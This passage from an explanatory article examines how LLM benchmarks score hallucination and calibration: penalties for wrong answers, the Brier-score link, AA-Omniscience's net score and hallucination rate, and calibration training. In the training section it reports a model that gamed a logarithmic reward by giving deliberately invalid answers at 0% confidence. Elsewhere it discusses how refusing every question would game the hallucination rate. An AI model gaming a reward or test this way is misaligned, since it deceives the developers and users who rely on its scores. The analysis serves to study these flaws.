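| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models but raised their scores when errors carried a penalty of 1. This happened whether or not the prompt stated the penalty, so the experiment is stronger evidence for penalizing errors than for announcing the penalty. Without the safeguard, however, stating the penalty raised the models' scores by 3 to 20 points out of 100, because they abstained more.

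Kalai and colleagues also report that a different safeguard raised accuracy when the prompt set no penalty for errors. That safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so the gain doesn't show that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, which is clear evidence of overconfidence. Detecting it did not require the models to state their confidence as a percentage.

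The paper acknowledges that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they use a chatbot. A model could therefore learn to follow the rule on tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. The rule also scores responses only as right, wrong or abstaining, so an answer that begins "I would guess" gets no credit for the hedge.

### The link to the Brier score

A benchmark that averages this rule over every threshold measures almost the same thing as one that reports accuracy and the Brier score. To see why, multiply the rule by 1−t. A right answer now earns 1−t, a wrong one costs t, and abstaining still earns 0. This doesn't change when a model should answer, but it stops the highest thresholds from dominating the average. (Without it, a single wrong answer at 100% confidence would make the average score minus infinity.)

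Suppose a model states confidence s and answers whenever s is above t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score on one question is

$$\text{right: } \int_0^s (1-t)\,dt = s - \frac{s^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^s t\,dt = -\frac{s^2}{2}$$

With the correctness label y equal to 1 or 0, both cases fit one formula:

$$ys - \frac{s^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\,y - (s-y)^2\,\right]$$

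The squared term is the Brier score for that question. Averaging over all the questions gives

$$\text{average score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{Brier score}}{2}$$

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, prove the same relationship. For the three models it gives:

- **A:** (0.80 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.34
- **B:** (0.80 − 0.196) / 2 = 0.302
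- **C:** (0.80 − 0.16) / 2 = 0.32

A model with 80% accuracy that answered every question regardless of the threshold would score 0.30, so B's confidence is almost useless to someone who acts on it.

The combined score, accuracy minus Brier score, also handles the two extreme cases. The model that is always wrong at 0% confidence has an accuracy and a Brier score of 0, and the one that is always right at 0% confidence has an accuracy and a Brier score of 1. Both therefore get a combined score of 0, the same as a model that always abstains. This is fair because a user who acts on confidence would never use either model's answers.

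It also removes the reward for deliberately giving wrong answers at 0% confidence. If A did this on its 20 harder questions, its combined score would fall from 0.34 to 0.324.

A test that asks for confidence covers every threshold in one run, whereas a test that states a threshold needs a separate run for each one. But the formula assumes that a model acts on the confidence it states, and DeepSeek-R1's many withdrawn answers in Cacioli's tests suggest that models don't always do so. Only a test that lets a model abstain can reveal this mismatch.

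### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is the best-known benchmark that already penalizes wrong answers. It launched with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health and other fields (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, the main result is now called the net score. It rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals, and it runs from −100 to 100, with 0 meaning as many right answers as wrong. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t at 0.5. The page also reports a "hallucination rate":

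$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give a right answer, not the share of its answers that are wrong.

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score (67) and the highest accuracy (79%). Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was third at 8%. In June, Artificial Analysis listed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

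Tiny models can do well on this measure because they can get a low rate by hardly ever answering. The table compares Fable 5.2 with an imaginary model that attempts only 2 questions in 100. Fable's wrong answers are inferred from its accuracy and net score, so the figures based on them are approximate:

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Model that rarely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | 1% |
| Wrong | 12% | 1% |
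| Partly right or not attempted | 9% | 98% |
| Net score | 67 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 1% |
| Errors among right and wrong answers | 13% | 50% |

The model that rarely answers is wrong half the time when it does, yet its hallucination rate is far lower than Fable's.

If developers trained for the hallucination rate alone, the easiest way to a perfect score would be to refuse every question. The rate can also get worse when a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right and 12% wrong and abstains on 18%, for a rate of 40%. If it then learns the answers to half the questions it used to decline, its results match Fable's and its rate rises to 57%, though it makes no new errors.

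This matters because the hallucination rate already affects a headline score. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* says that version 5.0 of the firm's overall index gives 10% weight to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is presumably 100% minus the hallucination rate. If the index applies those weights directly, Fable's results contribute about 10.04 points. That would fall to 10.00 if Fable correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of abstaining. Including abstention in the main score, as Kalai and colleagues want, can create a new bad incentive if the formula is wrong.

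The net score avoids this fault because another right answer always raises it. A developer who trained for it would get a model that answers whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold may be suitable for trivia, but it is too low for questions about drug doses. The net score also doesn't reward a model for distinguishing 60% confidence from 99%, and models B and C would both score 60. Testing at several stated thresholds, or asking for a confidence number, would fix this.

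### Training models for calibration

Developers can also train models for calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning in which the reward for each answer is its correctness label minus its Brier score. This reward is twice the average threshold score derived above.

They also tried a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score on a toy prediction task, and the model became the first of Kalai and colleagues' extreme cases. It gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, which gave it a perfect Brier score and ECE but an accuracy of 0. With the Brier version, accuracy was 34.4% and ECE was 0.02. The difference comes from the size of the penalties. With the Brier version, an honest attempt with probability q of being right earns q² on average, which is always more than the 0 points for a deliberately wrong answer.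 With a logarithmic penalty of the same weight, the deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever q is below about 65%.

A Brier term isn't always necessary. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a Brier term with rewards that depend on how many questions a model can answer at a given error tolerance, and reports that removing the Brier term made little difference or even helped.

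Training on stated thresholds proved harder. In an attempt by Wu and colleagues, the model behaved much the same whatever the threshold. A later paper by He and colleagues traces this to a common training method, in which the model answers each question several times and the software divides the differences in reward by their spread. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, a larger penalty increases the differences and the spread equally, so its effect disappears. They removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds. After these changes, as the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to about 81%.

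Their results on separate benchmarks suggest that the skill does not transfer well. They trained on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. The table shows how far a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9:

| | Accuracy if it must answer | Shortfall, threshold training | Shortfall, Brier training |
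|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 67% | 1 point | 4 points |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 27% | 0 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience | 20% | 21 points | 27 points |
| SimpleQA Verified | 8% | 37 points | 37 points |

(The accuracies are for threshold training, and those for Brier training are within about a point.) Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern, since AIME was nearly as hard for the model as AA-Omniscience. On AA-Omniscience, both versions had a negative average score, so abstaining on everything would have scored higher.

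Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what such training teaches. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On topics left out of the training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Part of that rise may come from a change in how the predictions were obtained, because the untrained models stated a number, while the researchers read the trained models' predictions from their internal activations.

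The predictions followed the models' actual accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions they followed how strongly the model favored one option over the others. The two usually agree, because a model that can answer a question correctly favors the right option strongly. They differ when a model strongly favors a wrong option, which is the kind of error calibration training most needs to catch. One model trained and tested on medical questions greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

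Yax and colleagues studied only small models that answered without reasoning, and larger models may generalize better. But if the finding holds more widely, developers who train for a calibration score could improve it by teaching a model which of the benchmark's topics it is bad at, and the model's calibration outside the benchmark would improve much less.

AA-Omniscience partly checks for this by keeping some of its questions private. When the current version launched in October, the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there was no sign that developers had trained on the public ones. But if the private questions cover the same topics, that comparison would miss a model that had learned which topics it is weak on. To catch that, a benchmark would need new topics as well as new questions.
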